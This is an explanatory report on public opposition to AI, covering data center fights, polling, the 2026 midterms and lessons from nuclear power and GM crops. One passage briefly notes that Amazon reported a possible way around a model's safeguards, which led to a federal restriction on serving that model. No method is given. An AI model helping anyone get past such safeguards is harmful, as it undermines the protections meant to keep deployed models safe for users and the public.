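# Public backlash against AI and its effect on the pace and funding of AI development

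## What counts as a backlash, and where AI development is exposed to it

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, especially in the United States. Residents fought the construction of data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings whose computers train and run AI systems. Several states paused new construction, and AI companies began to list public hostility among the risks to their business. It is harder to determine how much this opposition slows AI than how widespread it is, because a project that one town rejects may be built in the next county, and projects that are never built may have lacked money or electricity anyway.

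Project Blue is a $3.6 billion data center campus on the edge of Tucson, Arizona. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, planned up to ten buildings, with the first running as early as 2027, according to Western Water's *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal* (2025). In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously not to annex the land, which left the campus without city water for cooling. Pima County had already approved the rezoning and sale of the site, however, so Beale continued under county rules and switched to air cooling. Amazon Web Services, the planned operator, withdrew after that switch, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). The county closed the sale on Christmas Eve. Beale also won the rezoning of a second site, in nearby Marana, without a dissenting vote, ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*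 reported. In May 2026 Beale paused work for a time after a dispute with the city over water for dust control. It then turned to groundwater, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. By December the company was telling Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, that the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028.

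The campus is going up, one to two years later than the earliest date its developer gave. Because of the council's refusal, the project lost its water supply, its original design and probably its first customer. It is much less clear whether the refusal also delayed the project by a year, since "as early as 2027" was a best case and large building projects can run late without opposition. In December 2025, four months after the council's vote and with the cooling already changed, Beale still expected to start operating in 2027. The company moved the date to 2028 only in 2026, when crews were clearing the land, in a statement to KGUN 9 for *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction*. A delay in Tucson also doesn't mean that Amazon went short of computers, since it may have put them somewhere else.

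### What the word covers

Here, a backlash means opposition by the public, or by officials and media responding to it, that aims to stop, limit or punish the development or use of AI. In "What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?", Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) list street protests in India, Britain and France, pauses on data center construction from San Francisco to Thailand, and vandalism at an AI research institute in Montréal. They also complain that the target is often vague, with placards at the same kind of protest showing killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use.

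People who are angry at AI in general tend to direct that anger at whatever they can most easily oppose. Someone who fears for a job can turn up at a zoning hearing for a data center but has no vote on a language model. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats data centers as a proxy for wider worries, above all about jobs. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) adds higher prices for laptops and game consoles to these worries, since data centers are taking most of the supply of memory chips.

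Disappointment with the technology can produce the same symptoms as a backlash. In November 2026 a stock market crash wiped out some $3 trillion just after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, and President Trump blamed the election result. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, think he was wrong about the cause. AI stocks had already fallen sharply before the election. On October 14 the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. An investor who sells on that news doubts that the money will come back, which is different from opposing AI. The timing supports MacCarthy and Klaus but doesn't settle the matter, since investors may also have sold early because they expected the election result.

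Shortages are harder to distinguish from opposition, because both can leave a data center unfinished. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that, through 2028, American data center developers will have about a third less electricity than they need to run the chips sold in that period. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the large data centers due in 2026 to open late, and Latitude Media (2026) lists power, equipment and local opposition together as the firm's reasons.

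Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus meant to supply OpenAI with computing, shows how public opposition and limited power supply can combine to delay a datacenter. Oracle is the tenant. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) followed the project through official filings in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. The plan for on-site power relied in part on whatever gas turbines the developer could buy. In March 2026 the state land office refused to let the project's gas pipeline cross its land. Three days later the state environment department postponed its decision on air permits, citing roughly 7,155 public comments and the applicant's intention to amend its filings. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now forecast first power in 2029. The campus would have needed turbines and a pipeline even without opponents,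 though it might not have needed the pipeline they fought if the grid had had ample power.

Developers' own calls to go slower are a third thing that can be mistaken for a backlash. A company that holds back a model because it judges the model unsafe is not responding to public opposition, even if protesters welcome the decision. Such calls also tend to be conditional. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO) in October 2026. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a promise to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to take the other steps toward "pacing the frontier" only if the whole industry takes them.

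Officials also sometimes restrict AI for reasons other than public pressure. In 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from serving two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals, after Amazon reported a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone until the department relented a few weeks later. This was not a backlash under the definition above, because the department was responding to a security report rather than to the public.

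### What developers need, and who can withhold it

Anthropic's prospectus is useful for seeing where a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) could be hurt, because it lists what such a company cannot do without. But lawyers write prospectuses to cover every eventuality, so a warning in one is not evidence that anything has slowed.

| Input | Who supplies it | How the public can influence it |
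|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan | Hardly at all |
| Data centers | Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft; specialist builders | Through permits, power and lawsuits |
| Electricity | Utilities, or generators on the site | Through state regulators and anger over bills |
| Permits | Towns, counties, states, some federal agencies | Directly, at hearings and elections |
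| Skilled staff | A small international pool of researchers; the building trades | Weakly, through visa policy and an employer's reputation |
| Customers | Businesses, governments, individuals | Directly, by not buying |
| Outside capital | Shareholders, lenders, large technology companies | Indirectly, through expected profits |

Data center permits are the easiest for the public to influence, because local officials grant them and local voters can remove those officials. States are increasingly making these decisions too. In July 2026, New York enacted the first statewide moratorium, a temporary legal pause on new building. In one week of September, the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon announced pauses or refusals, according to the energy consultant Arif Gasilov in ITPro's *‘A handful of bad actors have done real damage here’*. Anthropic told investors that opponents now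 coordinate across jurisdictions and may target projects linked with the company because it is well known. Most of its data centers are in the United States, and TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that it is expanding abroad partly to reduce this risk.

Chips are at the other extreme, with little exposure to public backlash. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* identifies dependence on Taiwan as one of the main dangers in the filing, and American zoning boards have no authority there. Staffing is nearly as insulated. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the filing lists visa decisions as something politicians annoyed by Anthropic's public positions might use against it, but that would be a dispute with one company more than a popular movement.

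AI's capital is exposed to the public only indirectly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centers, chips and other lasting assets in 2025, and Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, expected this capital spending to rise 77% the next year. Goldman Sachs, counting only AI investment in the United States, estimated about $600 billion for 2026, or roughly 2% of the country's output. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, compare that figure with the roughly $3 trillion that six large technology companies have already committed to future purchases and leases, much of it for AI.

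Even the richest of these companies now raise money from outside investors. By mid-2026, SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its IPO and Alphabet had raised $85 billion by issuing new shares, according to Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). A change in investor sentiment therefore matters more than it did when these companies could fund their expansion from profits.

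Large computing commitments also make a developer more vulnerable to a backlash. TheZvi estimates that Anthropic's total roughly $800 billion. They include at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, but many of these payments are fixed, so it would still owe them if a backlash drove customers away.

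### Five things that can happen to a project

A backlash can affect deployment (putting AI systems into use) without affecting the research and training that produce them, or the other way around. The Commerce Department's order concerned only who could use two finished models. A shortage of data centers could instead slow training. MacCarthy and Klaus expect developers who are short of computing power to use less of it to train new models and more to serve customers, which brings in revenue. They welcome this prospect. Users would then see no problem with their current products, but the next generation of models would arrive late.

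Construction cases need to be sorted more finely because reporters use "blocked" for several different outcomes. Even when a project is canceled, the reason can be unclear. When a developer gave up a 250-megawatt data center in North Carolina, it cited zoning changes that had delayed construction. Fortune (2026) notes that residents had also protested, petitioned and complained at public meetings. The cancellation counts as a result of backlash only if their pressure led to the zoning changes.

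Knuhtsen and colleagues find that opposition rarely stops a project with real money behind it, but adds months to permits and hearings. Most of the projects that failed outright in their data had no equipment on order and no grid connection. They sell forecasts to investors in this industry and are scathing about rival estimates, but their distinction between the two kinds of project is sensible, and anyone can check it against local filings.

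Some projects move to another site after residents object. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after local opposition, and said it would look for another in the area (CBS 58, *Microsoft ends Caledonia data center plan after resident pushback*). The following January, the village board of Mount Pleasant, in the same county, unanimously approved 15 more Microsoft data centers, with little pushback according to Wisconsin Public Radio (2026). These may not be a relocation of the Caledonia project, because Microsoft already owned the Mount Pleasant land, which was zoned industrial (FOX6, *Microsoft data centers; Mount Pleasant approves expansion plan*), and might well have built there anyway.

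Other projects go ahead but cost more. Project Blue needed new wells and a new cooling system. Technology companies have offered to cover increases in local electricity bills, and Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments. Counts of stopped projects leave out data centers that open on schedule at a higher cost.

The last outcome, a project that nobody proposes, leaves almost no trace. Companies often drop a site quietly before any vote, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, so that opponents elsewhere have no public victory to cite. Some developers also announce several projects at once to see which clears its permits first, according to Latitude Media. Any count of lost projects will therefore miss some real losses and include some projects that were never going to happen. The often-repeated figure of 75 American projects worth $130 billion in early 2026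 also combines blocked projects with those that were only delayed.

### A setback or a slower pace

The long-run effect of a loss depends on whether growth resumes at its old rate. Suppose a developer doubles its computing capacity every seven months, the pace at which the record for the largest single AI data center has grown since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If opposition halts all growth for seven months and the doubling then resumes, the developer will from then on have half the capacity it would otherwise have had, because the doubling rate is the same as before. It will reach every later milestone seven months late, but the delay will not grow.

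Suppose instead that nothing halts, but hearings and redesigns lengthen the doubling time from seven months to eight. After 14 months, the slower developer has about 336 units, compared with 400 on the undisturbed path and 200 after the standstill. After 56 months, the slowdown and the standstill have each left a developer with half the undisturbed total. After 112 months, the slower developer has a quarter of that total and is 14 months behind, and the gap keeps widening. Measurements taken in the second year would therefore make the standstill look more serious, although the slowdown does more harm after month 56.

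Public opposition slows AI research only if it first leads to rules or to a loss of trust among customers and investors. Those must then reduce construction, product launches or funding by enough to affect researchers. VandeHei and Allen describe much the same sequence as the industry's nightmare: voters revolt, Democrats compete to restrict data centers, Republicans retreat, computing power runs short, and investors lose confidence.

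Any of these links can fail. Pima County, for example, approved a project that Tucson had rejected. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If construction slowed, they might therefore outbid other users and continue much as before. The companies may also have been planning more data centers than they could ever fill, as the analyst Paul Kedrosky suspects in remarks that MacCarthy and Klaus quote. In that case, some of the projects that protesters stop would have failed anyway, and stopping them would not hurt research.

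## What the public thinks of AI, and how much it affects votes

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, but in the longest-running survey most already were in 2023, well before the fights over data centers spread. Many more Americans use AI now than in 2023. Few voters seem to have chosen a candidate in November 2026 because of AI. Candidates still responded to the unease, so public opinion can affect AI companies without changing who wins an election.

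### Opinion in the United States

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, according to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, dates from June 2026. Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when people were first trying ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

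Young adults are an exception. In 2021, only 31% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, but that share rose to 47% by 2025 and 55% by 2026, according to Tynes (2026) in *Pew*. Worries about jobs seem to be a large part of the reason. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 73% of people under 30 expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

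Gallup, working with Bentley University, asked a different question and found a different trend. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). The eight-point rise from 2025 to 2026 therefore returned the share to about its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, the 2026 figure was nearly half, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

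In YouGov polls, the share of respondents who expect AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, when YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 adult citizens. It was 46% in a poll of 1,099 citizens that ended on April 2, 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Samples of this size have a margin of error of about four points, so the 13-point rise is too large to be chance, but the one-point drop by April 2026 could be.

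Opinion turned more negative at different times in these series, and none of them shows a long, steady rise in negative views that would match the spread of protests. They also measure different things. Someone could have felt uneasy about AI in daily life in 2023 but not concluded until 2025 that it would harm society.

How hostile the public appears to be toward AI depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. In a March 2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) let people answer that AI's effects on society would be equally positive and negative, and 27% did. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* reports that half of the 1,277 respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or did not answer. In October, almost everyone took a side when ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad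 for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Neither, both or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| YouGov, April | Future effects on society | 46% | 31% | 25% |
| YouGov with *The Economist*, March | Future effects on society | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| Reuters/Ipsos in NDTV Profit, September | Present impact on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |
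| ABC/Post/Ipsos in The Pulse of NH, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

Across these polls, the share of people with a negative view of AI varies by 18 points, and the share with a positive view varies by 33. Many people who call AI good when they have to choose will pick a middle answer when one is offered, so support for AI is less firm than opposition to it.

Polls show more clearly that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In polls with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) put the share at 71% on May 9–11, and YouGov (2026) put it at 65% three weeks later. Among people with an opinion, the later figure is higher, at 74%, because 12% gave no opinion in that poll and nobody did in the earlier one. By early October, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most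 Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

People who want AI development to slow down don't necessarily want it to stop. Very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to end AI development altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 73% put safe development ahead of keeping the American lead, while 23% put the lead first. These results are compatible because people can want both and still prioritize one. A politician who promises to slow AI therefore has majority support, but may lose some of it once China comes up.

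### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) covers 37 countries surveyed in the first half of 2026, with more than 41,000 respondents outside the United States. The median share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% overall, 40% in high-income countries and 31% in middle-income ones.

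Some European countries are catching up with the United States in their concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that concern rose within a year by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland and seven in the Netherlands, while the American figure barely moved. People can evidently expect harm from a technology without turning against it. South Koreans are among the most likely to expect job losses and more inequality from AI, yet 61% of them are equally concerned and excited, and they are among the least likely to be mainly concerned.

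Gallup, also in 37 countries, found that optimism about AI outweighs concern, though worry is high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Gallup's and Pew's results conflict less than they seem to, because someone who is both hopeful and worried may choose Pew's middle category, the most common answer in about half of the countries Pew surveyed.

The most careful evidence on attitudes to AI before and after ChatGPT's release comes from Switzerland. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) gave the same questionnaire to 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and to 1,488 people in July and August 2023. They set quotas for age, gender and language region to make each sample resemble the adult population. Respondents read a short definition of AI and then judged its use in seven kinds of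 decision. For each kind, they could also choose how much control humans should keep, from humans deciding alone to AI deciding alone.

Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases. Overall, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Gaps by gender, education and language region widened.

Both surveys used the same questionnaire, so changes in wording can't explain the rise, which came in the same period as Pew's jump in the United States. But there was no comparison group that ChatGPT had not reached, so other events in those 17 months could have contributed. For instance, Swiss news coverage of AI was growing fast, and people may have reacted more to the coverage than to the product. Baumann and colleagues compared two samples rather than tracking individuals, so they can't tell who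 changed their mind. About a third of those who started each survey dropped out or failed an attention check. The questions were also about letting AI take part in decisions, and someone who rejects that may not object to a chatbot or a data center.

### More use and more worry

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from roughly a third two years earlier, and nearly one in four use them every day, according to Tynes. The size of the increase is uncertain because Pew changed its question. Until 2026, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In the 2026 survey, more people expected AI to harm them and society than to help.

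The people who use AI and the people who worry about it are partly different groups. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. In March 2026, 62% of those who had seen AI in use but never tried it expected mostly or entirely negative effects. These figures don't establish that using AI makes people more positive about it, since people who already like AI are more likely to start using it. Young adults also don't fit the pattern, because they use AI the most and their concern has risen the most.

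People also judge AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the October poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos, half of Americans called AI good for them personally, while 57% called it bad for society. A person who finds a chatbot useful at work can keep paying for it and still want the government to restrain the company that makes it. That makes a large customer boycott unlikely but does not protect companies from regulation.

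### Data centers near home

Opposition to data centers is stronger than opposition to AI on most measures. Platformer cites a May 2026 Gallup report that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center in their area, while 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant. The energy news site Heatmap reported a 49-point shift against data centers in nine months. Such shifts usually measure net support, the percentage of supporters minus the percentage of opponents, so each person who changes sides counts twice. Even half that shift would be far faster than any change in the surveys on AI in general.

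Other pollsters found quite different levels of opposition to local data centers that spring. At the end of May, YouGov found 60% against a data center in their community and 24% in favor. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters between May 10 and 20 and found 34% against one near their home and 38% in favor, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*.

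The dates can't explain that gap. Milltown surveyed registered voters instead of all adults, drew extra respondents from five states with data center projects under way, and had more people who took neither side. Its clients would also have preferred a mild result, which is a reason to give the figure less weight but not to discard it. Milltown's 34% is the outlier. By October, two-thirds of Americans in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, and a larger share opposed them in their own communities.

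Among the firm's respondents, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one. Only 34% objected to a data center near home, so at least 15% of all respondents wanted a moratorium but didn't object to a local project. This is roughly the reverse of the usual "not in my backyard" complaint, in which people accept something in general but object to having it near their homes.

Milltown also found that only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. That share is low largely because few people live near one. If 5% of voters did and all of them were opposed, they would still make up only about 15% of opponents, because 34% of all voters are opposed. Axios cites the 8% figure as support for the view, which Brookings shares, that opposition to data centers reflects wider worries about AI, but the figure alone doesn't show this. Learning about motives would require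 knowing whether people who live near data centers are more hostile to them than everyone else.

An April Pew poll found that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on people's views of data centers. This is much better evidence for the stand-in theory. But people who live far from any data center can still have a material interest in them. They may expect higher electricity bills. They may also expect a project in the next county, since two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, while most existing ones are in cities.

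Opponents' online posts point toward such practical complaints. For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers. Opposing posts outnumbered supportive ones by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments. Of the opposing arguments, 43% concerned scarce resources such as water and power, 34% concerned secretive or disputed siting decisions, and 13% expressed general political opposition.

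Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, and the sorting rules inflated the count of opposing posts, because a post that only reported a rejected project counted as "against". People also tend to give reasons that a zoning board will listen to, whatever their original motive. Still, if three-quarters of the arguments concern water, power and secrecy, developers should be able to calm some of the opposition by addressing these concerns, which they could not do if the whole dispute were about AI taking jobs.

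### Direction, intensity and salience

Most of the figures so far show the direction of opinion, or which side people take. AI's critics also lead on intensity, or how strongly people hold their views. In October, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Salience, or how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues, can be low even when direction and intensity both look alarming for the industry.

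AI reportedly ranked 29th among 39 election issues in 2026, even though a majority in the same country called it bad for society. A voter can sincerely want AI slowed down but still choose a candidate for a position on prices or health care, because each vote is for a whole bundle of policies. Polls that ask only about AI don't require respondents to weigh it against other issues.

But the low rank may understate AI's importance. A voter angry about an electricity bill may name the cost of living as the main issue, even if a data center prompted the anger. A national ranking also averages places where nobody has proposed a data center with places where data centers dominate local debate. And low salience matters less at a zoning hearing than in a general election, because a few dozen determined people can fill the room while the indifferent majority stays home.

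In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Many of the most worried voters were therefore going to vote for a Democrat anyway. Voters who might have switched had no obvious party to switch to, because few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, though 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it.

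Small groups of voters can still decide close races. If 3% of voters choose on AI alone, and they split three to one for the candidate who is tougher on AI instead of evenly, the margin moves by 1.5 points.

### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale (2026). The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

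Analysts differ on how much AI had to do with the result. In August, VandeHei and Allen wrote that the industry's nightmare was already taking shape, and pointed to candidates whose support for data centers had hurt them in places such as Ohio. After the vote, the AI policy publication Transformer (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That conclusion better fits AI's low ranking as an issue. The national swing toward Democrats is also weak evidence of a vote against AI, since a president's party usually loses seats in the midterms.

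Campaign spending doesn't clearly show how much AI affects votes either. The AI industry's spending did not produce a Congress friendly to it. Transformer found that groups funded by the industry did poorly and that groups favoring stricter safety rules did well. But a group can improve its record by backing likely winners, and in 2026 a group that backed more Democrats would have done well whatever voters thought of AI.

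VandeHei and Allen's claims about the candidates are better supported. In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor, Tom Tiffany, a close ally of Trump, ran advertisements attacking his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become a hub for AI data. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate campaigned on halting data center development. The Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had once welcomed a $20 billion Amazon project, but he imposed strict conditions on developers before the vote. When both candidates have turned against data centers, voters who care about the issue have little reason to switch, so the election result won't show their influence even though they have already changed policy.

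The issue could also rise quickly in the ranking. Andy Hall, a Stanford professor quoted by Axios, expects a "real populist backlash" if unemployment moves by two percentage points and people blame AI. Most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so they would not need much persuading that it was the cause. Transformer considers strong federal legislation much more likely now than before the election, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

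## Earlier technologies that public opposition slowed, and what they show

Public opposition helped slow nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified crops in Europe, and some of the effects lasted for decades. In an essay for a forecasting contest, Trevor Klee argues that one well-publicized mishap would likewise set back artificial general intelligence (AGI) by "a few decades at least". AGI is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The essay relies on nuclear power, which is a weaker precedent than it looks, because American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident usually blamed for the decline. Genetically modified crops in Europe are a better precedent, since companies there gave up research that was still legal because they no longer expected to be able to sell the results.

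### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. Nobody died, but by September some 200,000 people were protesting in New York against nuclear power, according to Klee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, tightened its rules. After 1979 it issued no construction permit for a new reactor until 2012.

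Orders fell five years before the accident, according to the *Annual Energy Review 2003* from EIA, the US government's energy statistics office. This suggests that the accident did not stop the industry's growth.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Reactors licensed to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
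| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

In the four years before the accident, utilities ordered 13 reactors and canceled 37. Of the 124 cancellations through 2003, 53 came before 1979.

Jonathan Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, puts most of the blame on the market. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, when the oil shocks cut growth to around 3%. Utilities aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than their peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then climbed to about 20% around 1980, making plants that take many years to build much more expensive to finance. Utilities therefore had little reason to start a reactor, whatever their customers thought of nuclear power.

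Poberejsky and Gex (2024) give the accident a much larger role in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They point out that utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction before Three Mile Island, but 32 between 1980 and 1984. Abandoning a partly built plant means writing off money already spent, so it suggests much deeper trouble than dropping a plan. But interest rates were also at their highest in those years, and utilities had heavy overcapacity, so the timing also fits Koomey's explanation.

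The paper's main estimate is that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident. It comes from a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that stands in for a United States without the accident. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the order figures. Utilities canceled 71 reactors from 1979 on. Even if they had finished all of them, reaching 200 would have required about 130 more, which is 40 years of orders at the 1975–78 pace with no cancellations. A mix of other countries also can't account for problems specific to American utilities.

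The accident did clearer damage to plants already under construction. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke reports a study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of reactors started before the accident and finished after it. The median reactor cost 2.8 times as much as earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. These costs exclude interest, and Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) call this a serious omission in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. Leaving out interest probably understates the harm from delay, because a longer build means more years of interest.

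Only part of that increase came from the accident. Pielke notes that the number of federal guides on how to design and build a reactor had already grown from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and that builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. A steep rise was also not inevitable for the technology. The United States was the outlier among seven countries, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a study summary from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power and employed two of the study's three authors.

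Public opposition probably did raise the cost of building nuclear plants, apart from the effects of accidents and interest rates. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants cost more to build where politics was more environmentalist, while coal plants did not. Expensive credit or labor would have raised the cost of both. But the comparison can't rule out local conditions that matter only for reactors, such as earthquake risk in California, where politics is also environmentalist.

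*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) finds that the lasting worldwide fall in new nuclear plants came after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, mainly in democracies. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the start of the decline to 1975. US orders had been zero since 1978, so Chernobyl can't have reduced them, but it may have helped to keep them at zero. Makarin and colleagues also find that fossil fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns after Chernobyl, and that these donations became linked with votes against nuclear power. Competitors of an unpopular technology can therefore help to prolong a backlash they did not start.

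The slowdown took a long time to affect the electricity supply. Because builders kept finishing projects they had already started, the number of operable reactors rose until 1990, and nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990. In 2012 the regulator approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first approved in over 30 years, according to EIA. They cost about $35 billion, partly because few workers had ever built a reactor. In the terms used earlier for AI, the pause was more than a setback of fixed length, because it also made building slower and more expensive once construction resumed.

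Evidence on research is thinner. Poberejsky and Gex report that patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year to about 30 in 1980, and stayed below 50 for two decades. But most nuclear patents belong to a separate category for reactors, which had no comparable collapse. The fall in this one category was abrupt and happened in many countries at once, so it might partly reflect a change in how patent offices sorted applications.

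### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe turned against genetically modified (GM) crops without any accident like Three Mile Island. According to Hellemans's *Consumer fear cancels European GM research*, opposition peaked in the mid-1990s. In a December 2001 survey, 86% of people in the European Union (EU) still wanted GM foods only if they were proven safe. Governments stopped approving new GM crops for planting after October 1998. In June 1999, several environment ministers agreed to block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labeling and tracing.

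That agreement concerned sales. Companies could still grow experimental crops outdoors if they notified the authorities, but they largely stopped. Using the EU's register, Lheureux and Menrad (2004) found in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* that notifications fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. The number dropped from 254 to 61, and then to an estimated 33 in 2002, according to *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, the campaign group GMWatch's copy of a *Nature Biotechnology* article. The United States had no such collapse, with 900 to 1,100 notifications a year. The European and American totals aren't comparable, because a European notification covered 2.6 years of trials on average and an American one covered a single year.

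Seed companies pay for field trials largely to collect the safety data they need for approval, so trials lose much of their value when governments stop approving GM crops. In a survey for the European Commission, 61% of companies and 39% of research institutes and universities said they had canceled GM projects, citing the unclear legal situation, according to NZ Herald. These figures don't measure research spending, since a company that dropped one project counts the same as one that closed its laboratory.

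The freeze may also have discouraged research outside Europe. UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* describes a study of 558 innovations in crop quality, such as better nutrition or slower ripening. The number of innovations leveled off around 1998 and then declined. David Zilberman, an economist who worked on the study, links this mainly to the European freeze and its influence on regulators elsewhere. An industry-backed group paid for part of the study. European trials of these traits had been declining since 1995, however, and American trials declined too. Lheureux and Menrad attribute both declines to technical and commercial difficulties, which is a reason to doubt that the freeze had so large an effect, though it probably made the slump worse.

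Farmers outside the EU kept planting GM crops, which covered 58.7 million hectares worldwide by 2002. The only significant area in the EU was about 25,000 hectares in Spain. China's area of insect-resistant cotton grew by 40% in one year.

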